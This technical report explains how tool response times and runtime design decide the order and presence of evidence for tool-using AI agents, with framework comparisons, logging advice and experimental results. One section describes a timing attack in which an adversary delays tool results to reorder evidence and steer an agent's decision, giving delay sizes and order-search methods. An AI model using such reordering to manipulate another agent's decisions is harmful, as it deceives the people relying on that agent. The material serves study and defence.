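# How response times set the order of evidence in tool-using AI agents

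## How response times decide what an agent reads first

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task using outside software, called tools, such as a search engine, a company database or a calculator. When an agent needs several facts at once, the program around the model can query several tools in parallel, and some answers come back sooner than others. If the program passes each answer on as it arrives, caches, network speed and server load affect what the model reads first, and sometimes what it reads at all, even when the content of every source stays the same.

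### Tool calls and the context

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a five-step loop in which the model requests tools and the application runs them. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs the tool, then sends its output to the model in a second request. The model returns either a final answer or more tool calls. The part of the application that runs the tools and assembles the next request is the runtime.

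That second request contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's own call and the output. Together, this text is the context, and the model bases its reply only on the context and what it learned in training. A tool result can therefore affect a decision only by appearing at some position in the context. The model processes the context as a sequence, so putting the same four results in a different order creates a different input and may produce a different reply.

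The simplest agents run a loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons, calls one tool, waits, reads the result and reasons again. *SPORK* (2026), a study of ways to speed up agents, found that waiting for tools took up 16% of total running time for calls to business databases (with a simulated delay of at least two seconds), 19% for web search, and 37% when the agent also opened the pages it found. When calls do not depend on one another, a runtime can send them together instead of waiting for each result.

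Current models routinely request several tools in one turn. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, a guide for its Claude models, lets developers run these calls at the same time or one after another. It requires them to return all the results in a single message, each with an identifier that lets the model match it to its call. The identifiers do not determine the order of the results in the message.

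### A supplier check with four sources

Suppose a company uses an agent to vet a new supplier, and the agent queries four sources at once. A cached profile returns in 20 milliseconds, a news service in 300 milliseconds, a company registry in 2 seconds, and a court-record search in about 9 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but a wide spread is normal. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster runtime on coding tasks whose tool calls lasted from under a second to minutes.

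The four calls would take a little over 11 seconds one after another, but they take 9 when run together because the slowest takes that long. Three results are in after 2 seconds, and the other 7 are spent waiting only for the court record, so it is very tempting to let the agent start without it.

The same results can stand in three different orders, which the rest of the discussion needs to keep apart. *Call order* is the order in which the model requested the tools. *Arrival order* is the order in which results finish and become available to the agent. A *canonical order* is a fixed order for presenting results, which a developer chooses in advance and which does not depend on timing. For the supplier check the three might look like this:

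| Source | Response time | Place in call order | Place in arrival order | Place in a canonical order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company registry | 2 s | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Court-record search | about 9 s | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| News service | 300 ms | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cached profile | 20 ms | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The canonical order here puts legal records before press and profile, but any fixed rule would work, such as alphabetical order. Call order also does not depend on response times, but it can change from run to run because the model may list its requests in a different order each time.

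*ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026), a study of the effects of deliberately delaying tool results, defines arrival order as the list of tools sorted by finishing time, where tool *i* finishes at time *t<sub>i</sub>*. Calls 1 to 4 in the table finish at 2, 9, 0.3 and 0.02 seconds, so their arrival order is 4, 3, 1, 2.

That order hardly ever changes. The court record would arrive before the registry entry only if the registry became more than four times slower or the court search more than four times faster, so fluctuations of twenty or thirty percent don't affect the sequence. If the order were random, each of the 24 possible sequences would be equally likely, and the court record would come last in only a quarter of runs.

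Repeated runs do not average out the effect of order when results arrive in nearly the same order each time. A hypothetical model rejects the supplier in 70% of runs when it reads the court record first, 60% when it reads it second, 50% when third and 40% when last. If the results were shuffled, it would reject the supplier in 55% of runs overall. In arrival order, the court record almost always comes last, so the model rejects the supplier in very nearly 40% of runs. More runs would only measure that 40% more precisely. A model with the opposite leaning, from 40% when the court record comes first to 70% when it comes last, would settle near 70%. In both cases, the rejection rate stays about 15 percentage points from the shuffled average.

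Sources also differ in speed for systematic reasons. The profile loads quickly because someone has already stored a copy, while the court search has to go through a large archive. If the supplier wrote most of the profile and the complaints are in the court files, the agent gets the favourable evidence first in every run.

### Three routes from timing to a conclusion

*Reading order.* The most direct route runs through the sequence in which results stand in the context. How it works depends on how the agent reads. Moafi and Vashagh distinguish a stateless agent, which receives all its results in one prompt, from a stateful one, which takes them one per turn and records a provisional decision after each. In their notation, the state of a stateful agent after the *k*-th result is

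$$h_k = f(h_{k-1} \oplus o_{\pi(k)})$$

where $h_{k-1}$ is everything in the context so far, $o_{\pi(k)}$ is the result that comes *k*-th in the delivered order, $\oplus$ means "append", and $f$ is one turn of the model. In the supplier check, a stateful agent would have written down three provisional verdicts by the time the court record came in, and those verdicts are now part of the text from which it computes the next one. A stateless agent has no such trail. It still reads the four results in some sequence, and that sequence can still matter.

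*Early commitment* means deciding, searching or acting before all requested results have arrived. What the agent does next can then depend on which results are available. Two seconds into the supplier check, the agent has the profile, the news and the registry entry, so it might search next for the directors named in the registry. If it also had the court record, it might instead search for the plaintiff in a lawsuit. The court record arrives seven seconds later, but by then the agent has collected different evidence.

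*The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of which documents have arrived from the effect of the order in which they are read. Search agents were given the same six documents on different delivery schedules and allowed to act after only two had arrived. Timing still mattered when those two were sorted into a fixed order, because sorting cannot supply a document that has not arrived.

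A *deadline* is the time after which a runtime stops waiting for a tool and continues without its result. Voice agents have short deadlines because callers hear every delay as silence. Ultravox, a platform for such agents, limits tools to 2.5 seconds by default and lets developers raise the limit to 40 seconds. Under the default, the registry responds half a second before the deadline, while the court search misses it in almost every run. A late result can still correct the agent's first impression, but the agent never reads a dropped one. Unless the runtime reports the failure, the agent can't tell from its context whether the court search came back clean or was dropped.

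Sorting results into a canonical order solves only the problem of reading order. The agent may still act too soon, and the request for the court record may still time out.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the order of results changed a decision, that the agent trusts whatever comes back first, and that agents in use today favour fast sources. Evidence for one may not be enough to establish the others.

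The weakest of these claims is that order changes decisions. It requires only *order sensitivity*, which means that the same evidence, read in a different order, leads to a different spread of decisions. The comparison has to allow for variation between runs that use the same order, since a language model often gives different answers to identical input. Moafi and Vashagh tested four models on one task, using every possible order of four reports, and found order sensitivity in all four models.

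A model can be strongly sensitive to order without giving early results more weight. It may favor what comes first, which psychologists call *primacy*, or what comes last, which they call *recency*. It may also have no steady preference and respond to particular combinations. In the task just mentioned, Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sided with one report only when that report came late.

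*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between tools on a list, before any tool has run. Given two neutral descriptions, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in only 21%. Order mattered greatly to all of them, but Claude preferred the second tool. These numbers do not carry over to the supplier check, because they concern positions in a menu rather than results of finished calls. Even so, a strong order effect in the supplier check would not by itself show that the first result has the most influence.

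There is evidence of primacy in agents that search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models a page of search results with the same documents each time and swapped only the positions of one that supported a wrong answer and one that supported the right answer. In nine of the ten models, putting the document that supported the wrong answer first gave that answer a measurable advantage, from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the outset, the effect was undetectable in nine of ten. The two conditions also differed in how much evidence the models had in front of them, so the comparison does not isolate order or establish that active searching creates the bias. The study also tested position on a results page rather than time of arrival.

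Reading order would make deployed agents favour fast sources only if three conditions held together: the runtime delivers results in the order they arrive, response times differ reliably between sources, and the model gives more weight to what it reads first (primacy) on that kind of task. If the runtime puts results back in the order the calls were made, response times no longer affect reading order. If the model gives more weight to what it reads last (recency), delivering results in arrival order favours the slow court record over the quick profile.

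An agent can also favour fast sources when its model is not sensitive to the order of evidence. If the agent commits to an answer after 2 seconds, or its runtime stops waiting after 2.5, it uses the profile and never reads the court record, even if it weighs everything it reads fairly. A test that finds no primacy effect therefore doesn't show that a deployed agent treats fast and slow sources equally.

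Neither of the two studies closest to the subject measured this in live systems. Moafi and Vashagh replayed stored results in chosen orders and calculated the delays that would produce each order, but did not impose those delays on running tools. Ren and colleagues used fixed sets of documents and a frozen search index. This design isolates timing as the cause of a changed decision, but it cannot show how often the necessary delays occur in ordinary use or which sources benefit from them.

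### From parallel calls to the study of timing

The question is recent because agents have only recently begun to make several calls at once. Under ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model chose each call only after reading the previous result, so response times did not affect the order in which it read them. In November 2023, OpenAI announced that its models could call several functions in a single message. Its example was a request to open a car window and turn off the air conditioning, which until then could take several round trips.

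A month later, in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) presented a system that works out which calls depend on others and runs the independent ones together. It was up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct. Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to increase speed, but they also noted that ReAct agents sometimes stopped early based on partial results. This was an early report of the commitment problem in agents that made only one call at a time.

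Parallel calls still left the model idle until results came back, a wait that asynchronous designs removed. In *Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024) built a voice agent at Salesforce that reacts to events as they happen, so a conversation can continue while tools run. *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, December 2024) describes a system in which calls do not block the model and each result enters the context when its tool finishes, so the model reads results in the order they arrive. Commercial products have since adopted the approach. In Google's interface for live voice agents, function calls do not block the model unless a developer chooses otherwise, according to Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*.

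For some time researchers treated delay mainly as a matter of efficiency. *AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark from May, deliberately delays tool results to test whether an agent can work on another task while it waits. In June, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) came closer to the subject of this report, though its concern was software correctness. It describes a case in the agent framework LangGraph where parallel actions took effect fastest first, while the message history showed them in the order they were called.

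Direct studies of result timing followed in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Vashagh described the delay attack in a preprint, then he and Moafi extended the work to more models, more tasks and a set of defences. Their agents made a choice based on a fixed body of evidence. In October, Ren and colleagues studied agents that could search for more evidence, and measured how much the delivery schedule changed what the agents found.

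## Finding where timing enters an agent

Response times can affect the model only through the runtime, so a developer can look for timing effects by following one request through the runtime's code. At each step, the developer can check whether the next prompt would change if one tool took ten times longer.

### Tracing one request

For an agent like the supplier check, the trace has five steps:

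1. The model issues its calls. Count how many it puts in one turn, because results can overtake one another only when several calls are open at once.
2. The runtime starts the tools. Check whether they start together, one after another, or each as soon as its call appears in the model's output.
3. The tools run. Look for anything that two calls share, such as a file, a database record or a cache.
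4. The runtime collects the results. Find the line that stores a result, and check whether it files the result under its call or adds it to the end of a list. Check also what it stores when a tool times out.
5. The runtime sends the next prompt. Find out what triggers it, which may be the last result, the first result, a timer or a user who has started speaking.

Step 1 depends on the model, so reading the code doesn't settle it. Sajjad Khan, in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, gave three models the same task, setting up a database in five steps. GPT-4o mini issued several calls in 30 of 30 turns, Llama 3.2 in 3 of 30, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none of 60. The steps depended on one another, so issuing them one at a time was safer. Anthropic says its models since Claude 4 make parallel calls by default for independent lookups.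 Changing an agent's model can therefore introduce a timing problem.

Frameworks differ at step 2. According to *Tool Executors*, Strands Agents runs all the calls of a turn at the same time by default. OpenHands' coding framework runs one tool at a time by default. Its documentation, *Parallel Tool Execution*, labels parallel execution experimental and warns of race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which operation finishes first. According to *Parallel Tool Calling*, Letta also runs tools one at a time by default, and developers opt in to parallel execution for each tool.

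A simple test covers most of the remaining steps. It takes one saved model message containing all four calls, replaces the tools with stored results, and builds the next prompt twice, delaying the cached profile by ten extra seconds the second time. If the two prompts match word for word, that delay did not affect the model's input. The test never runs the model, so random variation in its answers can't affect the comparison. Each tool needs its own delay, and at least one delay should exceed the deadline, because a runtime that keeps call order may still drop a late result. Stored results can't show whether one tool affects another, so step 3 needs live tools or a careful reading of their code.

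### Waiting for results and ordering them

Both Python fragments below start the four calls together and wait for all four to finish. The function `run` returns each result with its call's identifier.

```python
# Call order
results = await asyncio.gather(*(run(c) for c in calls))
messages.extend(results)

# Arrival order
for task in asyncio.as_completed([run(c) for c in calls]):
    messages.append(await task)
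```

`gather` returns results in the order it received the tasks, regardless of which finished first. In the supplier check, the first fragment therefore always produces registry, court record, news, profile. `as_completed` yields each result when it finishes, so the second fragment produces profile, news, registry, court record.

In *wait-for-all delivery*, which engineers also call batching or a barrier, the agent holds every result until the last has arrived and then presents them together. Both fragments do this, but the second still presents the results in arrival order. A developer who knows only that an agent waits for all results can't tell in what order the model reads them.

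Moving the request to the model inside the second loop would add early commitment, because the model would respond to the profile after 20 milliseconds and then get the other results one per turn. Ordinary tool calls usually prevent this because the model's interface requires a result for every open call before the conversation continues, but asynchronous calls allow it.

### What current interfaces do by default

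A normal function call pauses the model's turn until the application responds, according to OpenAI's *Async tool calling*. Anthropic's interface takes all the results of a turn in one message. In both cases, the developer's code writes the results into the next request and so sets their order. Anthropic's sample program loops through the calls in the order the model listed them, so the results follow that order too. Anthropic's guide warns against sending each result in a separate message, because doing so "teaches" Claude to avoid parallel calls. A runtime that appends results separately could therefore change the agent's later behaviour as well as the order of its evidence.

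OpenAI also offers asynchronous calls for GPT-6 Astra and later models. A developer marks a tool with `async: true`, and the model continues while the application runs it. The application can deliver each result as it finishes, so the results reach the model in arrival order. It can also supply a wait tool that lets the model name the pending results it needs. The model then waits only for those results, so if it waits for the registry but not for the court search, it takes its next step without the court record.

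LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as graphs of connected steps, has two mechanisms that a developer should check separately. ToolNode, its standard component for running a turn's tool calls, uses `gather` and returns messages in call order. Parallel branches of a graph run in a *superstep*, and LangGraph applies their updates only after every branch in that superstep has finished. The Python version of LangChain's *How to create branches for parallel node execution* warns that these updates "may not be ordered consistently". It doesn't say that finishing time decides the order, so a developer would have to test whether it does in a given version.

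To make the order predictable, LangChain recommends having each branch write its output to a separate field with a sorting key. The step where the branches meet then sorts the outputs. In the JavaScript version of the guide, the key is a reliability score, so an output scored 0.9 comes before one scored 0.1. An example from Pydantic, which makes another Python framework, sorts merged results alphabetically for the same purpose.

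Google's Agent Development Kit has tried to run all the function tools in a turn in parallel since version 1.10.0 for Python, according to its guide *Increase tool performance with parallel execution*. A single synchronous tool blocks the others while it waits. If the court search were synchronous, the 20-millisecond profile could be delayed nine seconds. The guide doesn't cover the order of results. A third-party course, *advanced function tools*, describes the kit as running calls with `gather` and returning the results together, which would preserve call order.

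Not every model in the Gemini Live API, Google's interface for voice agents, follows the non-blocking default for tool calls that Google Cloud describes. Google's *Tool use with Live API* lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview as supporting only synchronous calls, while the older 2.5 Flash Live Preview supports both synchronous and asynchronous calls.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, normally has a server answer a tool call with the final result. For long-running work, its *Tasks* extension allows the server to return a task handle instead, and the client then checks repeatedly whether the result is ready. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the extension is part of the 28 July 2026 specification. Tasks first appeared in the November 2025 version. A client must declare support, after which the server determines for each request whether to create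 a task. The same tool can therefore return a result directly in one run and a handle in the next.

Polling also changes arrival times. If a client checks its tasks every ten seconds, the registry entry from second 2 and the court record from second 9 both become available at second 10. Their order then depends on which task the client checks first. The client also controls whether the model waits, since the protocol covers only the exchange between client and server.

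| Interface | When the model continues by default | What sets the order of results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI function calls | After the application returns the results | The application |
| Anthropic tool use | After one message with all results | The application |
| LangGraph ToolNode | After all calls in the turn finish | Call order |
| LangGraph parallel branches | After all branches in the superstep finish | No consistent order unless the developer sorts |
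| Google Agent Development Kit | After the parallel calls return, according to the third-party course | Unspecified in the guide; call order if it uses `gather` |
| Gemini Live API | At once on Google Cloud; after the result with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview | Delivery by the application, which can follow arrival |
| Model Context Protocol | When the client passes on a result; Tasks requires the client's support | The client |

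### Why a tidy log can hide a race

Tools may not act in the order in which the messages list their calls. Khan showed this with a database task in an unmodified release of LangGraph's ToolNode. The models requested five actions in the right order, from creating the database to sending it live traffic, but ToolNode started the calls together, and each took effect when it finished.

Across the three models, 33 turns contained more than one call. The result messages kept the order of the calls in all 33, but the actions took effect in a different order in 24. For GPT-4o mini, the actions took effect out of order in 4 of 12 turns with two calls and in all 18 turns with five. Two calls can easily finish in the requested order by chance, but only one of the 120 possible orders of five calls matches the request.

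Two checks linked the reordering to speed. When Khan gave all the tools the same delay, no reordering occurred, and in every run the actions took effect from fastest to slowest. Waiting for each call to finish before starting the next removed the problem in all 33 turns. Khan simulated the tools' delays and effects, so the counts show how the fault works but don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

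In the worst runs, the test program sent live traffic to a database that did not yet exist. But a developer reading the conversation history would have seen the database creation at the top and the traffic switch at the bottom.

ToolNode's message ordering helps an agent that gathers evidence, because response times do not change the order in which the model reads the results. They can still change the content. Suppose the supplier agent makes calls in one turn to refresh the company profile and to read it. If the read finishes first, it returns the old profile. The history still shows the refresh before the read, so the model may treat the old profile as new.

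Event logs can mislead in the opposite direction. Strands keeps each tool's events in sequence, but events from different tools may interleave. A developer could mistake this record of tool activity for the order in which the model read the results. To distinguish the two, a log must record both when each result finished and where it appeared in the prompt.

### Parallel branches and shared state

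Several branches or agents may write their findings to one shared record, which the model later reads. The way the framework combines these writes determines which findings survive. In LangGraph, according to LangChain's *Graph API*, most fields keep only the last value written. A developer can attach a reducer, a function that combines the old value with the new one, for example by adding to a list.

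According to LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE*, LangGraph stops with an error if two branches write to the same field in one superstep and the field has no reducer. Khan found 34 outside projects on GitHub with an issue or code change that mentioned this error. Writes in different supersteps raise no error, and the later value replaces the earlier one. In ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, a to-do list disappeared at the end of a run because a later step had overwritten it with an empty value.

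The same loss occurred in Letta, where agents can share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, Khan asked four agents at once to read a shared plan and add their next step. Of the 24 additions, 18 were lost, leaving an average of one per round. When each write replaces the previous one, the slowest writer is most likely to keep its addition. If the four branches of the supplier check overwrote one summary field as they finished, only the court record would remain.

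A shared message history can fail in a similar way. In *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls*, a LangGraph user describes two parallel calls, A and B. B's result arrived first and went into the history, another agent added a message, and then A's result arrived. OpenAI's interface rejected the history because the results no longer directly followed their calls. Without the other agent's message, the two results would have been in arrival order and would not have caused this error.

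Graphs with branches of unequal length can start a step too soon. Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* shows that a step fed by a short branch and a longer one runs twice, because its inputs arrive in different supersteps. If that step judges the supplier, its first judgement uses only the short branch. This timing depends more on the number of steps in each branch than on how many seconds they take. A join edge makes the step wait for both branches, and LangChain's *Deferred nodes in LangGraph* introduced a setting that holds a step until all parallel branches have finished.

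### Background subagents and voice agents

A subagent is a separate run of a model that works on part of a task and reports back. It resembles a slow tool to the main agent, but its finishing time depends on how many searches it makes and how long each takes. Suppose the supplier agent has one subagent search the news and another search the court files. The first reports after 30 seconds, the main agent starts drafting a recommendation, and the second reports after four minutes. The court evidence then enters the context after a draft that already favours the supplier.

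Tracing a subagent means repeating the five steps inside it. Its report may depend on which of its own results came back first, even if the main agent waits for every subagent and reads their reports in a fixed order.

In voice agents, the caller's behaviour also affects when the model gets a result. LiveKit's *Async Tools for Voice Agents* shows a refund tool that takes about 14 seconds. By default, the conversation stops while the tool runs. Since version 1.6.0, released in June 2026, a tool can send an early progress message that lets the conversation continue. Later updates wait until both the agent and the caller are idle, so a caller who keeps talking can delay them.

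If the caller talks over the agent, LiveKit also discards the tool's result while the tool's code keeps running. The tool's log may then record a successful court search whose result never reached the model. By default, LiveKit drops pending updates when one agent hands the call to another.

Google's Live API lets the application choose how a late result enters the conversation. `SILENT` adds it to the context without prompting a reply, `WHEN_IDLE` delays the reply until the conversation pauses, and `INTERRUPT` makes the model respond immediately. In Google Cloud's example of an interruption, the model announces a flight booking and never answers the caller's question about the time.

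Models sometimes call a tool again while the first call is still running. LiveKit runs both calls by default, but developers can make it reject the second as a duplicate. The check compares only tool names, so a court search on the supplier's parent company would be rejected if a search on the supplier itself were still running. If the first search had finished a few seconds sooner, the second would have run.

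### Duplicate requests where the faster reply wins

*A simple fix for LLM tail latency* (Lai, 2026) describes a phone agent at the company HOAi that deliberately sends every model request twice and uses the faster response. Most replies took under 1.5 seconds, but a few took 10 to 20 seconds. If 1% of requests are that slow, a 25-turn call with one request per turn has about a 22% chance of at least one long silence.

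HOAi replayed 50 real requests to compare sending each request twice with using OpenAI's more expensive priority service. The median time to a complete response was 1.35 seconds for both. The slowest response took 3.5 seconds when HOAi sent each request twice and 9.8 seconds with the priority service. Lai did not compare the content of the faster and slower replies to the duplicated requests.

Sending two copies of each request could change the content of the reply the agent uses, because two replies to the same prompt often differ. If the runtime uses the first *complete* reply, shorter replies have an advantage. Suppose a model requests a court search in half its replies, and replies without the search always finish sooner. The agent would then search only when both replies request it, which is a quarter of the time. Choosing the reply whose first word arrives first would weaken this advantage.

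Duplicate tool requests carry a different risk. If two copies of a company registry update at different times, the one that responds first may supply an older record. The prompt would contain one registry result in its usual place, with no sign that the other copy had returned a different one.

### What to log

A useful log has one record for each tool call. For the court search, with times in seconds from the model's request, it might look like this:

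```json
{
  "call_id": "court_search",
  "call_position": 2,
  "dispatched_at": 0.00,
  "completed_at": 9.04,
  "presented_at": 9.06,
  "prompt_position": 4,
  "cache_status": "miss",
  "timed_out": false
}
```

Dispatch time is when the runtime starts the tool, and completion time is when the result becomes available to the runtime. Presentation time is when the runtime sends the model a prompt containing the result. The time from dispatch to completion is the tool's delay, and the time from completion to presentation is how long the runtime held the result. In this record, the court search was second in call order but fourth in the prompt, so the runtime moved it.

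Many frameworks have built-in points for recording the first two times. Strands, for instance, emits events before and after each tool call. Presentation time and prompt position need to be recorded when the runtime sends the next prompt, after any sorting or shortening. All times should come from the same clock, since a half-second difference between two servers' clocks could reverse the apparent order of the profile and the news.

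| Where timing enters | Symptom | Fields to log |
|---|---|---|
| The model puts several calls in one turn | Timing effects appear after a change of model | Model version, number of calls in the turn, call position |
| The runtime appends results as they finish | Prompt order matches completion order | Completion time, prompt position |
| The model continues before all results arrive | A decision or new search comes before a requested result | Completion and presentation times, time of each model request |
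| The runtime stops waiting | A slow source is missing from the prompt | Timeout flag, deadline, late completion time |
| A cache answers | A source moves ahead on repeated runs | Cache status, age of the stored result |
| Tools share a record | The message order looks right, but a result is out of date | Dispatch and completion times, version of the record |
| Branches write to one field | Earlier findings vanish | Writer, time of writing, old and new values |
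| Branches have unequal lengths | A step runs twice, first with partial evidence | Run number, inputs present at each run |
| A subagent works in the background | Its report appears after a draft conclusion | Dispatch, completion and presentation times, prompt position |
| A voice session delays or discards a result | A successful call has a late presentation time or none | Completion and presentation times, interruptions, handovers |
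| The runtime uses the faster duplicate | Short replies or older records become more common | Both replies, both completion times, which one the runtime used |

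## Judging how far reading order changes a decision

To find out whether reading order changed a decision, someone has to run the model many times on the same evidence in different orders. A log can show that the court record came fourth in the prompt, but not whether the agent would have rejected the supplier if the record had come first. Researchers have run such comparisons in several settings, and the effects range from too small to measure to a complete reversal of the decision. The comparison isolates reading order only if the model has every result before it makes its final decision.

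### The same reports in two orders

Moafi and Vashagh report the largest effects. They built six decisions with no correct answer: choosing a cloud backup service, a shipping partner, a software release, a microgrid, a tree-planting programme and a water supply. Each has three options, and the tool reports describe trade-offs between them. Before running any model, the researchers picked one option as the target. They then counted how often a model chose it under two orders of the reports. The natural order is the order in which the tools would finish without interference. The researchers fixed the other, the attack order, in advance and used it for every model. Each count covers 30 runs, each in a new chat, and the wording of the reports stayed the same throughout.

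The prompts told the models not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance, reliability or relevance. Without that instruction, a model might have had good reason to react to order, because a fast answer may come from an old cached copy.

The tree-planting agent reads four reports, on equity, heat reduction, tree survival and cost. The equity report favours one programme, the heat report favours another, and the survival and cost reports favour the third. The equity report comes first in the natural order and last in the attack order, and the other three stay in the same sequence. Qwen3 chose the equity programme in none of the 30 runs with the natural order and in all 30 runs with the attack order.

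The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model chose the target, first in the natural order and then in the attack order. A dash means the model did not take that task.

| Model | Cloud backup | Shipping partner | Software release | Microgrid | Tree planting | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 → 83 | 10 → 67 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 57 → 93 | 80 → 90 | 3 → 3 | 100 → 100 |
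| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 → 7 | 100 → 80 | 93 → 90 | 10 → 30 | 47 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3 | – | – | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 → 13 | 13 → 20 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 → 93 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 90 | 13 → 67 | 93 → 77 | 100 → 100 |

In the cloud-backup task, the same change of order had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from never choosing the target to choosing it in 83% of runs, while Gemini fell from 100% to 7%. Someone who used this order to promote the target would have succeeded with GPT-5.6 Sol but made Gemini much less likely to choose it.

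The cloud-backup and shipping figures come from Vashagh's earlier preprint, and the two authors report them without significance tests. They did test the 16 comparisons in the other four tasks and found eight statistically significant shifts, all toward the target.

The other eight comparisons don't all show that order made no difference. In the water-supply task, three models already chose the target every time, so the attack could not raise the rate. Gemini's rate rose from 10% to 30% in the microgrid task, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 39. With 30 runs per order, no shift smaller than 37 points reached significance, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 15 or 20 points, which would matter to anyone whose supplier was under review.

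Rewording the prompts and reports in two ways left Qwen3's shift unchanged. Changing the options' letters had more effect. Under one relabelling Qwen3 still went from 0% to 100%, but under another it went only from 53% to 77%. With Gemini, part of the effect came from the option's letter, and one relabelling cut it to 3%. If a test always lists the options the same way, a preference for a letter can look like a preference about evidence.

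### What all 24 orders show

Four reports can be read in 24 orders, and comparing an attack order with the natural order covers only two of them. For tree planting, Moafi and Vashagh ran every order ten times on four models. They then compared how often two runs disagreed when the order was the same and when it was different.

| Model | Disagreement, same order | Disagreement, different orders | Target chosen, lowest to highest order |
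|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10% | 13% | 0–40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 30% | 0–100% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 52% | 0–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 47% | 0–100% |

The same-order column measures run-to-run variation, which is high for Claude, at 27%. A developer who ran Claude once in each of two orders and got different answers would therefore learn very little about the effect of order. Qwen3 varies much less from run to run, and most of its disagreement comes from order. Terra's two figures are close, but a test that shuffled the order labels still found a link between order and decision in all four models.

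Order sensitivity does not guarantee *steering*, which means moving a decision toward a target option by choosing the order of evidence. Terra was sensitive to order, but no order led it to choose the target in more than 40% of runs. Claude was also sensitive, but it already chose the target in most runs with the natural order, so reordering could not raise that share much.

Picking the best of 24 orders after ten runs each tends to exaggerate that order's effect, because some orders look good by luck. Moafi and Vashagh therefore tested the most effective order for each model on 30 fresh runs. Terra went from 0% to 60%, Gemini from 37% to 100% and Qwen3 from 0% to 97%. For Claude, the search found no order stronger than the natural one. The fixed attack order had left Terra at 3%, so a model that seems immune to one rearrangement may still be vulnerable to another.

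The amount of reordering is a poor predictor of how much the decision changes. Reversing the four reports left Claude at 93%, close to its 87% in the natural order in that batch of runs, while an order that changed the relative order of only three of the six pairs took it to 0%. The effect depended on where particular reports were placed. Moving the equity report from first to last accounted for all of Qwen3's shift, while the shifts in Gemini and Claude depended mostly on the positions of the heat and cost reports. Gemini's rise from 47% to 93% therefore can't be treated as a simple preference for whichever report comes last.

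The researchers also removed one report at a time, leaving six possible orders. The highest rate for any order fell from 100% to 32% for Gemini and to 75% for Qwen3. This may mean shorter sets of evidence are safer, but removing a report also changes the decision, and the two sets of runs took place a month apart.

### An attacker who can only slow things down

Moafi and Vashagh present these shifts as a security problem. Their attacker can only delay results, and can't read or edit the prompt, access the model, or change, add, remove, duplicate or speed up any result. A tool that would have finished at time $t$ finishes at $t + d$, where $d$ can't exceed a limit $D$, beyond which the runtime gives up on the call. Anyone who can load the machine's disk or processor, slow down a data source or influence the task scheduler might be able to cause such delays. A check that compares each result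 with a cryptographic fingerprint of the original would find nothing wrong, because every result is authentic.

In the simulated tree-planting schedule, the four reports finish after 50, 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds. To make the equity report come last, the attacker has to delay it by 151 milliseconds, from 50 to 201, and doesn't need to delay the others. The fixed attack never needed more delay than this in the four-tool tasks, and few people would notice a pause that short.

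The attack is most practical between tools that finish close together, and the small figure depends on this. In the supplier check, the profile returns after 20 milliseconds and the court record after 9 seconds, so an attacker would have to delay the profile by almost 9 seconds to put it last. A voice agent with a 2.5-second deadline would drop the profile long before that. Swapping the profile with the news result would take a delay of only about 281 milliseconds. The attack fails against any runtime that puts results back in call order.

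To use the best order for a particular model, an attacker also has to learn which one it is. The search over 24 orders used 240 runs per model. A smaller search can work. When the researchers chose an order using five runs of each, it raised the target rate on the remaining runs by 100 points for Qwen3 and 60 for Gemini. But the attacker must still see many of the agent's decisions on nearly the same task.

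Moafi and Vashagh calculated these delays but did not measure how long a deployed runtime would wait, so the value of $D$ in practice is still unknown. Because the tasks have no correct option, a shift from 0% to 100% shows how far a decision can move, but not that the agent made a mistake.

The models also did little or no reasoning before answering. When Terra reasoned a little rather than not at all, its shift shrank from 83 points to 37 in the software-release task and from 53 to 10 in the microgrid task. Part of this reduction occurred because Terra, with some reasoning, chose the target more often to begin with. None of the six models is among the strongest available in December 2026, and the experiment did not test long reasoning. The size of these effects in today's best models is therefore unknown, and the percentages above are a poor guide to it.

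### Findings from medicine and biology

Medical cases have correct answers, which makes them a useful check on the synthetic tasks. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences averaging about 26 findings. A model receives one finding per turn and either waits or ends the case by picking one of ten diagnoses. For each case, the researchers marked the turn at which the findings first single out the correct diagnosis, then reshuffled only the findings before that turn.

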